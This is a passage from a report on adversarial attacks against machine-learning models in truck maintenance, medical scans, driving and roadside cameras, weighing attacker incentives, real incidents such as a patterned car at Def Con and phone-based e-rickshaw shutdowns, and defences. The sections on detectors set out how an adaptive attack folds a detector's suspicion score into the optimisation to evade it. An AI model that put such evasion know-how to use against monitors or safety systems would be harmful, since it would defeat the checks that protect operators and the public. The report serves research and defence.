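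Contestants adapted to the rule. The winning team capped its forecasts of remaining life to reduce the risk of predicting failure too late. The organisers had changed the distribution of remaining lives in the final test, partly to catch methods that relied on such caps.

### What false alarms cost a fleet

Scania later released data on another engine part, which it calls Component X to protect trade secrets. *SCANIA Component X dataset* (Kharazian, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) lists the company's costs as 7 to 10 for a needless check, depending on how urgent the alarm was, and 200 to 500 for an alarm that comes too late or not at all. The larger figures cover breakdowns on the road and expensive changes to a customer's transport plans.

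Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X*, tested a model on 5,045 of these trucks. Their model combines many decision trees and is not a neural network, but the costs apply to any model. It flagged 128 of the 142 trucks that were approaching a failure, but also 3,147 of the 4,903 healthy ones, so only about one alarm in 26 was genuine.

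Their results and Scania's prices are enough to work out the bill for other policies, and for two imaginary attacks.

| Policy | Bill |
|---|---|
| Act on the model's alarms | 37,733 |
| Treat every truck as about to fail | 49,671 |
| Never check any truck | 56,100 |
| Act on the model's alarms after an attack makes every healthy truck seem about to fail | 55,812 |
| Act on the model's alarms after an attack makes every failing truck seem healthy | 87,051 |

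Without an attack, needless checks account for 30,951 of the total cost of 37,733, or 82%. Using the model still costs about a quarter less than checking every truck. An earlier published model in Dimidov and colleagues' comparison cost 49,671, exactly as much as treating every truck as about to fail. Dimidov and colleagues concede that so many false alarms turn predictive maintenance back into something like routine checks of every truck.

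Hiding failures would cost the operator far more per truck than raising false alarms. To hide every failure, an attacker would have to change the model's answer for 128 trucks, which would cost the operator an average of 385 per truck. Making every healthy truck seem about to fail would mean changing 1,975 answers and would cost the operator about 9 per truck. Both figures are for the worst case, in which the attack succeeds on every truck. The proportions may also differ in Scania's real fleet, because the company altered repair rates before it released the data.

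The table doesn't include the loss of trust. Jung and colleagues (2025) warn that wrong fault diagnoses may reduce an operator's trust in the system as well as causing unnecessary costs. At Scania's prices, acting on alarms is still worthwhile when 25 out of 26 are false, but a mechanic who keeps finding nothing may disagree. If mechanics ignored half the alarms at random, the total cost would rise to about 46,900, halfway between the cost of acting on all of them and the cost of never checking. An attacker who can only cause false alarms could therefore also cause missed failures, by teaching people to ignore the monitor.

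### When small losses add up to more than an accident

In both Scania datasets, the many small losses already add up to more than the few large ones. The winning entry in 2016 had costs of 5,420 from needless checks and 4,500 from missed faults. For Component X, needless checks cost five times as much as late and missed alarms. This is partly deliberate, since an operator who follows the decision rule accepts dozens of needless checks to avoid one breakdown.

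Needless interventions can together cost more than an accident. If an accident costs $H$ and a needless intervention costs $c$, then $H/c$ needless interventions cost as much as the accident. Suppose false forecasts send 5% of a million cars to a workshop for a $200 check. The checks cost $10 million in total, although no owner loses more than $200 and a morning. That is more than the loss from an accident that only wrecks a $1 million machine, but if the accident would kill someone, a comparison in dollars leaves out the most important harm.

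Ordinary false alarms are spread over the year, so an operator can plan for them. An attack on a model that the whole fleet shares could set them off together, for instance with a single pattern of changes like the one that worked across many simulated engines. If Scania's workshops could check 200 trucks a day and the 3,275 alarms from Dimidov and colleagues' test all came at once, the checks would take more than 16 days. The 128 trucks with real problems would wait about eight days on average, and some would break down while waiting.

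A missed failure that is priced only as a financial loss often also carries some risk to people. Scania's 2016 data concern the system that supplies compressed air for braking and changing gear, yet the contest rules describe a missed fault only as something that may cause a breakdown, and set its cost at 500. Suppose one missed fault in a thousand led to an accident that cost 1,000,000 in the same units. The average missed fault would then cost 1,500, and the probability of a fault that justifies a check would fall from 2% to about 0.7%. The operator would have to send many more healthy trucks to the workshop, and most of the money it spent on preventing that accident would look like needless maintenance.

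## Who would carry out such an attack, and what has happened so far

The losses in Scania's data come from ordinary, unintended errors. An attack needs someone who can reach the model's input, knows how to change it, gains from the resulting error and has no easier way to get the same benefit. Laboratory studies usually assume the first two conditions and include little about the other two.

### What an attacker needs

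The last condition can be written as a comparison. Let $G$ be what success is worth to the attacker. Suppose an adversarial attack succeeds with probability $s_a$ at a cost of $c_a$, and the best simpler method succeeds with probability $s_b$ at a cost of $c_b$. The costs include the attacker's time and the expected punishment, so a method that is hard to detect costs less. The adversarial attack is the better choice only if

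$$s_aG-c_a>s_bG-c_b .$$

Limited knowledge of the model reduces $s_a$. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, while those with full knowledge always succeeded. Papernot and colleagues succeeded much more often against commercial models, but they could query those models freely. An attacker usually gets full knowledge only by breaking into the company first, and someone who has done that probably has easier ways to cause harm.

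Suppose that success is worth $100,000. A simple method that costs $5,000 and works half the time would net $45,000 on average, while an adversarial attack that costs $20,000 and works 33% of the time would net $13,000.

The possible attackers differ in what they start with and what they want.

| Attacker | Starts with | Could gain | Simpler option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | Access to files or sensors | Revenge, or cover for a mistake | Change the medical or maintenance record |
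| Fraudster | Often control of the input, such as a scan or a used battery | Insurance payments, warranty claims, a higher resale price | Submit the most favourable genuine reading |
| Vandal | Access to signs and vehicles in the street | Amusement or protest | Remove the sign or block the car |
| Criminal gang | Skill at breaking into networks | Ransom | Lock the victim's files |
| State | Money, time and specialists | Disruption that it can deny | Attack the control system directly |

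Fraudsters, such as the dishonest dermatologist in the medical scenario, best fit the conditions for such an attack because they control the input and need the error to go unnoticed. Insiders have good access but seldom need to fool a model. Raff and colleagues point out, for example, that changing a diagnosis by altering a scan takes considerably more effort than altering the patient's record.

They consider governments to be at special risk because hostile states can pursue many kinds of attack at once, and banks because the rewards are high. A state might also value slow damage that looks like bad luck, such as repeated maintenance on aircraft engines that don't need it, though such damage would be of little use to a vandal or a gang.

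### What security companies see

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that actual attackers use simple tactics against systems that contain machine learning. Several of the team worked for companies that run such systems, including Norton and Meta.

Researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, a deep learning system that looks for fake web pages designed to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that people had known for decades.

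This sample could easily miss a strong attack because it contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. PGD left the medical classifiers wrong but fully confident, and a page that fooled the detector in the same way would have passed without expert review. The data therefore show that simple tricks work, but provide much less evidence about whether anyone also uses elaborate ones.

Their second case is Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The upper layers stop bulk attacks, including those that send many queries to learn how the system responds. Few events reach the last layer, where deep learning helps most. The system also delays its response, so spammers may not know which of their actions gave them away. A car is easier to probe, because an attacker can rent one and watch how it reacts to a sign.

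The third case is a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by counting queries, but a method that uses fewer queries may take much more of a person's time. Apruzzese and colleagues found that, of 88 papers on attacks and defences at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money and none measured human effort.

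Later work on network security mostly supports this view. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intruders, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. According to the paper, simple, blind changes to network traffic are more practical because they require no knowledge of the model.

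Attackers can produce adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to fool a model, without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. This search takes longer than one that uses gradients.

Whether attacks have already happened therefore depends partly on the definition. Gilmer and colleagues' broad definition covers any input designed to cause a mistake, so it includes phishing pages that evade a detector, which are common. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, an entry in a public catalogue of threats to AI, lists the discovery of "adversarial examples" in a commercial detector's logs as an incident. These examples may be the same kind of page that Apruzzese and colleagues examined, and calling them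 adversarial doesn't mean that anyone computed a perturbation.

### The incident record

No injury, misdiagnosis or loss of a machine appears to have been publicly traced to an adversarial attack on a model that drives, reads scans or monitors equipment. The most systematic evidence for this is a few years old. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the incident database in 2022, and Raff and colleagues published their review of supposedly real attacks in 2025.

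Raff and colleagues started from a list kept by MITRE, a US research organisation, and added well-known papers that claim to describe practical attacks. They left out cases that lacked enough detail or relied only on human effort. None of the eight remaining cases involved a car, a medical scan, an engine or a battery. Several were demonstrations by researchers, such as a printed patch on a hat that hides the wearer from face recognition. In another, researchers got malware past a commercial antivirus program by adding text that the program associated with harmless files.

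The clearest criminal loss occurred in China, where fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a government office's face recognition, then issued false invoices and obtained $77 million. This shows that criminals will fool a model when enough money depends on it. But they imitated a real person's face and did not use the tiny perturbations that most researchers study.

### The patterned car at Def Con

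In August 2026 a physical attack on a commercial roadside camera made by Flock was in the news. Flock's cameras read number plates and record a car's make, colour and other visible details, often for the police. Bill Swearingen, a security researcher, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computed pattern and drove it past one of them at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026), the camera recorded the Yaris but did not classify it as a car.

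Swearingen's project reports 31.7 million trials against eleven detection systems, using a program that changed the pattern whenever a detector recognised it. *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock*, an Italian report from Assodigitale, describes these as digital trials with simulated printing and filming, and with full access to the models' weights. Against a detector taken from a real camera, the best result was 148 misses in 240 cases (61.7%). The project has not shown that any single pattern works against all eleven systems, and it has not published the Flock camera's alert logs.

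A second test was less successful. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the video producers Donut Media tried the wrap on a Yaris in front of a Flock camera. When the car had no wrap, the camera detected a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. Swearingen says that the camera takes no photograph when its confidence is below 75%. It still detected the car with the body wrapped, and stopped only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

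These tests show that a computed pattern can sometimes make a commercial camera ignore a car, and that at least some people have a motive to try it, since they object to being tracked. They don't show that a driver could escape the network. If each camera missed the car 61.7% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of passing ten unnoticed would be

$$0.617^{10}\approx0.8\% .$$

A person would also recognise the car at once. The tests harmed nobody, and because they involved no driving software, they provide little evidence about whether a self-driving car would hit a patterned vehicle. Schappert (2026) reports in *Fighting Flock* that other opponents of the cameras use physical barriers, which require no computation.

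### What saboteurs do instead

In early July 2026, Indian newspapers reported that pranksters were using phones to stop electric rickshaws in traffic. This is the clearest recent sabotage of batteries on the road, and it also needed no false sensor readings. Many of these vehicles have battery controllers with a Bluetooth connection and no password, so a stranger nearby can switch the battery off. Hindustan Times' *The Chinese app behind viral e-rickshaw shutdown videos* describes a test, with the driver's consent, in which the vehicle stopped and the driver could not restart it with the key.

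The pranksters wanted videos, and some presented the stunt as revenge for reckless driving. Many of the drivers rent their vehicles by the day. One lost 400 to 500 rupees in earnings, and others reportedly paid strangers 100 to 200 rupees to get their vehicles moving again, according to The Tribune's *How are people remotely switching off e-rickshaws with a smartphone app?* There is no official count of the drivers affected, and many of the videos are unverified. Kumar (2026), in *Pranks gone rogue*, reports that drivers fear a sudden stop on a busy road could be fatal.

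The Indian government had several apps removed from the app stores, but this did not change the controllers. In *We Tested JBD, Daly & JK BMS After the E-Rickshaw Hack*, Dharagesh (2026) bought controllers from three widely used makers and found that all three accepted commands from unauthenticated devices.

These controllers are battery management systems. A prankster can switch off the battery in seconds and see the result immediately, whereas gradually distorting the controllers' estimates of battery health would take weeks or months and might never stop the vehicle.

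An extortionist could also damage a battery more directly, without fooling a model. Researchers demonstrated this in *E-Trojans* (Cagrande, Cestaro and colleagues, 2024), with ransomware for an electric scooter's battery that exploited ordinary security flaws and halved the scooter's range in three hours.

People who object to driverless taxis have also chosen simple methods. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised some of the taxis by obstructing them, which is closer to knocking over a stop sign, an example from Gilmer and colleagues, than to using a sticker computed to fool the car's software.

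Criminals who target hospitals mainly use ransomware, which locks a hospital's files until it pays. Raff and colleagues attribute the lack of adversarial attacks on hospitals to their low benefit and the high effort they require. A hospital that cannot open its records has an urgent reason to pay, but causing a wrong cancer diagnosis earns an outside criminal nothing unless it is part of a fraud or a threat.

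States also seem to prefer direct attacks. Britain and EU countries say that Russia's security service was behind a December 2025 attack on Poland's power grid, which could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people if it had succeeded. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) also mentions attacks on refrigeration in French supermarkets. The article doesn't suggest that any of these attacks worked by deceiving a prediction model.

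### How much the lack of reports proves

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that real attackers don't compute gradients, since some may do so undetected. They call this a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for a proof that is practically impossible to give, and want researchers to develop forensic methods for adversarial examples.

The difficulty is that a successful attack can look like an ordinary error. If there have been $n$ attacks and each has an independent chance $d$ of being recognised and reported, then

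$$P(\text{no reports})=(1-d)^n .$$

With $d=1\%$, a hundred attacks would have a 37% chance of producing no reports, and about 300 attacks would have a 5% chance. With $d=50\%$, five attacks would have a 3% chance. The lack of reports is therefore stronger evidence against attacks where investigators would probably find the cause.

The chance of discovery seems highest when someone alters a road sign to fool cars. A serious crash leads to an investigation, the car may have saved video, and the sticker may still be on the sign. The chance is probably much lower for insurance fraud with perturbed scans, because the patient is unharmed and the insurer has no reason to examine the pixels. A needless engine inspection is also unlikely to prompt a search for false data, since mechanics expect some false alarms. For insurance fraud and engine monitoring, the lack of known cases is therefore weak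 evidence that nobody has tried.

It is better evidence that such attacks are not widespread. Criminals tend to repeat and sell methods that make money, and a widely used method is more likely to be noticed. Attackers' successful use of simpler methods is also direct evidence of what they prefer. According to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: phishing, misuse of valid accounts, flaws in public-facing applications, or flaws in remote services.

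### Whether AI agents change the choice

AI agents, which carry out long series of steps on a computer with little supervision, have already made hacking easier. In April 2026, British ministers warned that AI tools could replicate abilities once limited to a small number of skilled criminals, as Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk users in orchestration, roughly how well they coordinate automated tools, rather than in technical skill.

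So far, attackers have mainly used this help to carry out familiar attacks faster. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The attackers used no new vulnerabilities, but Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* quotes the centre as saying that they could now work quickly, persistently and at low cost. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says that weaknesses that might once have gone unnoticed for years can be found within minutes.

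With AI, attackers can do more than they have so far. In late October 2026, governments and companies were rushing to fix two critical flaws that AI had helped to find in a programming language used by 70% of websites. An AI agent could help someone write a gradient attack, but the methods are short and public, so writing the code was probably never the main obstacle. Agents may make more difference by helping attackers get into a hospital's or factory's network, where the attackers could alter scans or sensor readings. But attackers with that access could also lock the files and demand a ransom.

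Lowering the cost of attacks wouldn't necessarily lead attackers to choose adversarial ones. Suppose agents reduced the cost of both methods to zero in the example with a $100,000 prize. The simple method would bring in $50,000 on average, compared with $33,000 for the adversarial attack, so the attacker would still choose it. That would change if agents made attacks on unknown models much more reliable, for instance by building better substitute models.

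It could also change if victims improved their ordinary security. If the simple method succeeded only 10% of the time, it would bring in $5,000 at the original costs, compared with $13,000 for the adversarial attack. Raff and colleagues expect a shift like this eventually at companies that improve everything except their models' resistance to attack.

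## What defences achieve and what they cost

Operators can respond to adversarial attacks by training the model to resist them, by proving that small changes to an input cannot affect the model's output, or by trying to spot altered inputs. They can also arrange the rest of the car, clinic or plant so that a fooled model does little harm.

### Adversarial training

In ordinary training, a program searches for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss on the training examples small. In adversarial training, it searches for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has made the worst change the limit allows:

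$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}J_\theta(x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is an attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a deep network, so the program approximates it with PGD. For each batch of examples, it runs the attack against the current weights, often for seven to ten steps, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered examples, which keep their correct labels. Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary weight update, so training with a ten-step attack takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

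*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared defended image classifiers with ordinary ones in July 2026, using the RobustBench leaderboard. The table shows the most robust model on each set of photographs. Accuracy under attack means accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

| Photographs and perturbation limit | Best defended model, under attack | Same model, unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
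|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the best defence on the leaderboard fails on about a quarter of attacked images, and it makes about 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered images as the best ordinary model. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so a better one may exist now.

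If the ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong, the break-even formula from the debate about the sceptics' case gives the share of attacked inputs above which the defended model makes fewer errors overall:

$$\frac{5.9}{5.9+75.28}\approx7.3\%$$

for CIFAR-10, 16% for ImageNet and 32% for CIFAR-100. This comparison is a little unfair to adversarial training, because the best ordinary models often have better designs. When Bunzel compared all the defended models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, between about half and two thirds of the average gap remained.

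More data and computing power can narrow the gap. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues added images from a generative model to the real ones and trained a large network for 10,000 epochs on a cluster of Google's AI chips. It reached 95.76% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 74.97% under attack. A smaller network trained on real images alone was 77.2% accurate on unaltered images and 56.9% under a PGD attack. With nine generated images for every real one, those figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. A hospital with a few thousand scans of a rare disease would struggle to do the same, since a generator trained on so few scans might leave out the unusual cases that matter most.

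### Why resistance can cost accuracy

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reviews the usual explanation for the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, which is that some image features help to predict the label but change under tiny perturbations. Using these features makes a network accurate but fragile, while ignoring them makes it more robust but leaves it with less information for predicting the label.

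A simplified example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a scan has one clear sign of disease that gives the right answer 90% of the time, and 1,000 faint texture measurements. Each measurement averages +0.1 in sick patients and −0.1 in healthy ones, with independent noise of standard deviation 1, so any single one is nearly useless. But the noise in their average is only $1/\sqrt{1000}\approx0.032$, so the sign of that average is right in

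$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1}{0.032}\right)\approx99.9\%$$

of cases, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An attacker who shifts every measurement by 0.2, a fifth of its own noise, reverses the average and cuts accuracy to 0.1%. A model that uses only the clear sign is right 90% of the time with or without this attack. No training method can give 99.9% accuracy and resistance together here, because the extra accuracy comes entirely from the measurements that the attacker can reverse.

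Real data may be less extreme, but the title of *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) suggests that medical images contain many features of this kind.

### Scans with and without a loss

Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, found no measurable loss. Their network helps hospitals choose a CT radiation dose that is low but still shows faint objects, rather than diagnosing patients. It rates how visible such an object is in an image and marks its position. The 30,000 images came from scans of a plastic test block, parts of which contained cylinders 3 to 7 millimetres wide.

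An attack that searches for the smallest effective perturbation changed the original network's rating in 52% of cases. Its success rate fell to 7% after adversarial training on the rating task, and to 13% after training that also covered localisation. The retrained network found and located the cylinders about as well as before, with no statistically significant difference.

The drop to 7% probably overstates the protection. The attack had no fixed size limit, yet it failed on nearly half the images before the defence was added, while the simple one-step method fooled the same undefended network up to 75% of the time. A better search might have fooled both versions of the network more often. The one-step method still fooled the retrained network about 60% of the time when each pixel could change by about 0.1 on the normalised scale, although it almost never succeeded at limits below 0.01.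 A plastic block also varies much less than patients do, which may be why the network could stop relying on fragile features without losing accuracy.

In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered lung ultrasound images but not on unaltered chest X-rays. It gave little protection on mammograms, raising accuracy by no more than five percentage points at most attack strengths. A clinic therefore can't use a study of one kind of scan to infer how much accuracy it would lose on another.

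### Defences for a distance estimate

In driving, a defence can remove one danger and create another. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the model that OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance program, uses to estimate the distance to the car ahead. The attack used a stronger version of PGD to digitally alter the part of each video frame that showed that car. The table gives the average error in metres. A positive error means the car ahead seemed further away than it was, and a negative one means it seemed closer.

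| Defence | Car within 20 m | Car at 60–80 m | Extra time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 | 8.49 | None |
| Blurring | 25.57 | 2.20 | About 0.02 s |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | 5.04 | −21.25 | About 0.02 s |
| Adversarial training on four attacks | 5.84 | 1.47 | None |
| Cleaning with a generative model | 4.98 | −3.77 | 1–2 s |

Random changes to the image removed most of the dangerous error at close range but made distant cars seem more than 20 metres closer, which could cause needless braking. The generative model works too slowly for driving, since a car at 30 mph covers 13 to 27 metres while it cleans one image. Adversarial training looks best in the table, but when the images contained only random noise, the retrained model had an average error of −43.04 metres for distant cars, compared with 0.14 metres for the original model. The −43.04 metre result is odd, because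 the retrained model did far better at the same distance under every computed attack, so somebody should repeat the test before anyone relies on it.

Chen and colleagues also took their training and test images from the same collection of attacked images. They apparently did not compute new attacks against the retrained model, and this omission makes a large difference. When Balli and colleagues trained their CT network on ready-made adversarial examples, it gained no resistance to new ones, so they had to compute fresh examples throughout training.

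Training a model against one attack can make it more vulnerable to another. A stop-sign detector that Chen and colleagues trained on signs with stickers scored 40.8 out of 100 under the one-step gradient attack, compared with 72.7 for the original detector.

### Guarantees from random noise

A test can miss a successful attack, so some researchers instead seek a certificate, a mathematical proof that no perturbation within a stated limit changes the model's answer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of test images for which a program can prove this. Accuracy under attack is always at least as high, so the true worst-case accuracy lies between the two figures.

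Randomised smoothing is the best-known way to get certificates for large networks. The operator makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common label as the answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ at every pixel value. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the most common label, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that no perturbation shorter than

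$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the answer. The length here is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The guarantee works because a short perturbation moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. Most of the old cloud overlaps the new one, so the vote can't change much.

Take pixel values from 0 to 1, $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$. Then

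$$R=\frac{0.5}{2}\,(2.326+2.326)\approx1.16 .$$

An attacker who spreads a change of this length evenly across a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels can alter each of its 150,528 values by 0.003, about three quarters of one brightness step out of 255. The certificate would cover a change of 0.3 steps per value, which was enough to defeat Ma and colleagues' chest X-ray model, but not a change of one full step.

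The certificate would not protect against a sticker. Turning a single black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of $\sqrt3\approx1.73$, which is already outside the certified radius. A sticker that covers 20 × 20 pixels and changes each value by 0.5 alters the image by a distance of about 17, or 15 times the radius. A printed sign with an altered face covers many more pixels. Some newer certificates cover patches, but only up to a stated size, and an attacker in the street can use a bigger sticker.

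A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can be certified. Smoothing is slow, because with 1,000 noisy copies per image, a car with one camera at 20 frames a second needs 20,000 runs of the network every second. More noise increases $\sigma$ but hides detail, which lowers $p_A$ and the model's ordinary accuracy.

### Detectors of altered inputs

A detector leaves the model unchanged and tries to flag inputs that someone has tampered with. Some detectors look for unusual values inside the network, while others change the input slightly and check whether the model's output changes. Both kinds compute a suspicion score $s(x)$ and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold.

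An attacker who knows about the detector can include it in the calculation:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ J(x+\delta,y)-\lambda\,s(x+\delta),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much weight evasion gets. Researchers call this an adaptive attack. Without one, a test shows only that the detector catches people who don't know it exists. The Go program that a retrained adversary beat shows how little such a result can mean.

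A new detector for radiology has not yet passed this test. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska proposed it in October 2026 in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*. It adds a little random noise to each scan and compares the model's answers before and after. They expect the noise to disrupt a computed perturbation but hardly affect a genuine image. They tried it on chest X-rays, brain MRI and photographs of the retina, with three networks and four attacks. On average, it caught 94.8% of the altered images that changed the model's answer and wrongly flagged 3.0% of genuine images. In a test on one chest X-ray network that also counted failed attacks, it caught 86.1% of altered images, though missing a failed attack does little harm.

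The attacks in this test stopped as soon as the label changed, which left the altered images close to the decision boundary, where a little noise easily tips the answer back. An attacker could simply continue until the model was highly confident in the wrong answer. The linear image model from the start of the report shows that noise need not undo such an attack. The attack lowered that model's score by 5.9, while random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, the strength the researchers recommend as a general setting, typically moves it by about

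$$0.03\times0.01\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx0.12 .$$

The answer would barely change, so the detector would raise no alarm. Real networks are not linear, and the noise clearly did disrupt the attacks that the researchers tried. But an attacker could also average over the noise while computing the perturbation,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[J(x+\delta+\eta,y)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the random noise. Eykholt and colleagues averaged over photographs in much the same way to design their stickers.

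Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska say that nobody can craft an adaptive attack on their method, but they do not report trying. They point out that a rival detector, which examines the network's internal values, is vulnerable to attackers who adapt to it. RobustBench restricts entries that rely on randomness because such defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. Until somebody runs an adaptive attack, the 94.8% measures only how well the detector catches attacks that were not designed to evade it.

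### Defences outside the model

A digital signature works like the hashes that Finlayson and Kohane recommend, but the scanner or sensor computes it with a secret key, so an attacker who changes the data can't produce a matching signature. The receiver also needs a time stamp or counter, or an attacker could replay old readings with valid signatures. Together, these measures would stop someone on a hospital network from altering CT scans unnoticed, or a device on an aircraft's data bus from injecting false engine readings, unless the attacker obtained the key. They would not protect against a sticker on a road sign or radio interference with a voltage sensor, because the device would sign data that are already wrong.

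A second sensor can help with changes in the physical world, but even a small overlap in failures removes much of the benefit. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss an obstacle once in a thousand times, so that independent failures would coincide once in a million times. If 1% of each sensor's failures come from a shared cause, the rate is about

$$0.01\times0.001+(0.99\times0.001)^2\approx0.000011,$$

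or eleven times higher. False lidar data shaped to match the camera images would create such a shared cause. A stored map can also help, by contradicting a false 85 mph sign that the car's sign memory would otherwise preserve.

Arunkumar and colleagues found evidence in engine data that physical consistency checks can limit wrong maintenance decisions. Such checks also slow an attacker who changes readings gradually. If a check lets a forecast drift from its expected course by at most 0.1 cycles per cycle, the attacker needs at least 300 cycles to shift it by 30 cycles. A tighter check gives the attacker less room but raises more false alarms when sensors drift on their own.

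Since an attacker can keep the model's confidence high, people should also review some cases at random, before they see the model's answer. Suppose an insurer checks 2% of claims and its specialists recognise half of the fraudulent ones they see. A doctor who submits 300 altered images then has a chance of

$$(1-0.02\times0.5)^{300}\approx5\%$$

of never being caught. If the doctor uses only borderline moles and the specialists recognise one in twenty, the chance rises to 74%. The insurer could improve its odds by sometimes asking another clinic to examine the patient, because a second photograph would not contain the perturbation.

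### The gap to safety standards

In 2023, a team of researchers compared defended classifiers with the failure rates that safety standards allow. They tested eight attacks against many defences, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. No defence helped against every attack, and all of them reduced accuracy on unaltered images. To compare the results with the standards, the team calculated

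$$\text{failure rate}=\frac{\text{wrong classifications}}{\text{total computing time in seconds}} .$$

Under attack, the models failed roughly 0.1 times per second on digits and 100 times per second on photographs. Citing the car safety standard ISO 26262, the team set the limit for life-threatening failures at $10^{-9}$ per second. The failure rates were therefore roughly 100 million times the limit for digits and 100 billion times the limit for photographs.

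These multiples don't mean much because, as the team acknowledges, the failure rate depends on the computer's speed. A model that misreads one image in ten fails 100 times a second if it processes 1,000 images a second, but once a second if it processes ten. The limit of $10^{-9}$ per second is also doubtful. The strictest target in ISO 26262, $10^{-8}$ per hour, is 360 times stricter, but it applies to random hardware faults. For software, the standard prescribes development and testing methods and sets no failure rate.

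The comparison also treats every wrong label as a dangerous failure and assumes someone attacks every image. The stop-sign simulations showed that a car can stop every time even though its detector often misses the sign. ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a requirement between independent parts that back each other up, although the team argues that each component must meet the requirement alone.

The test can't establish an upper limit on failures either, although the team describes the result as one. Each attack used 100 images and few steps, and the team acknowledges that stronger attacks may exist. Even a defence that withstood the attacks on all 100 images could have a true error rate of 3%.

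Still, as the National Academies' comparison showed, ordinary errors alone leave models far short of the safety limit. The most robust CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered images. At 20 images a second, that is about 1.3 mistakes a second. To meet even the team's lenient limit, the rest of the car would have to prevent all but about one in a billion of those mistakes from causing harm.

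### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act explicitly mentions adversarial examples. It requires developers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model err. The Act doesn't specify a perturbation limit or a minimum accuracy under attack. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules.

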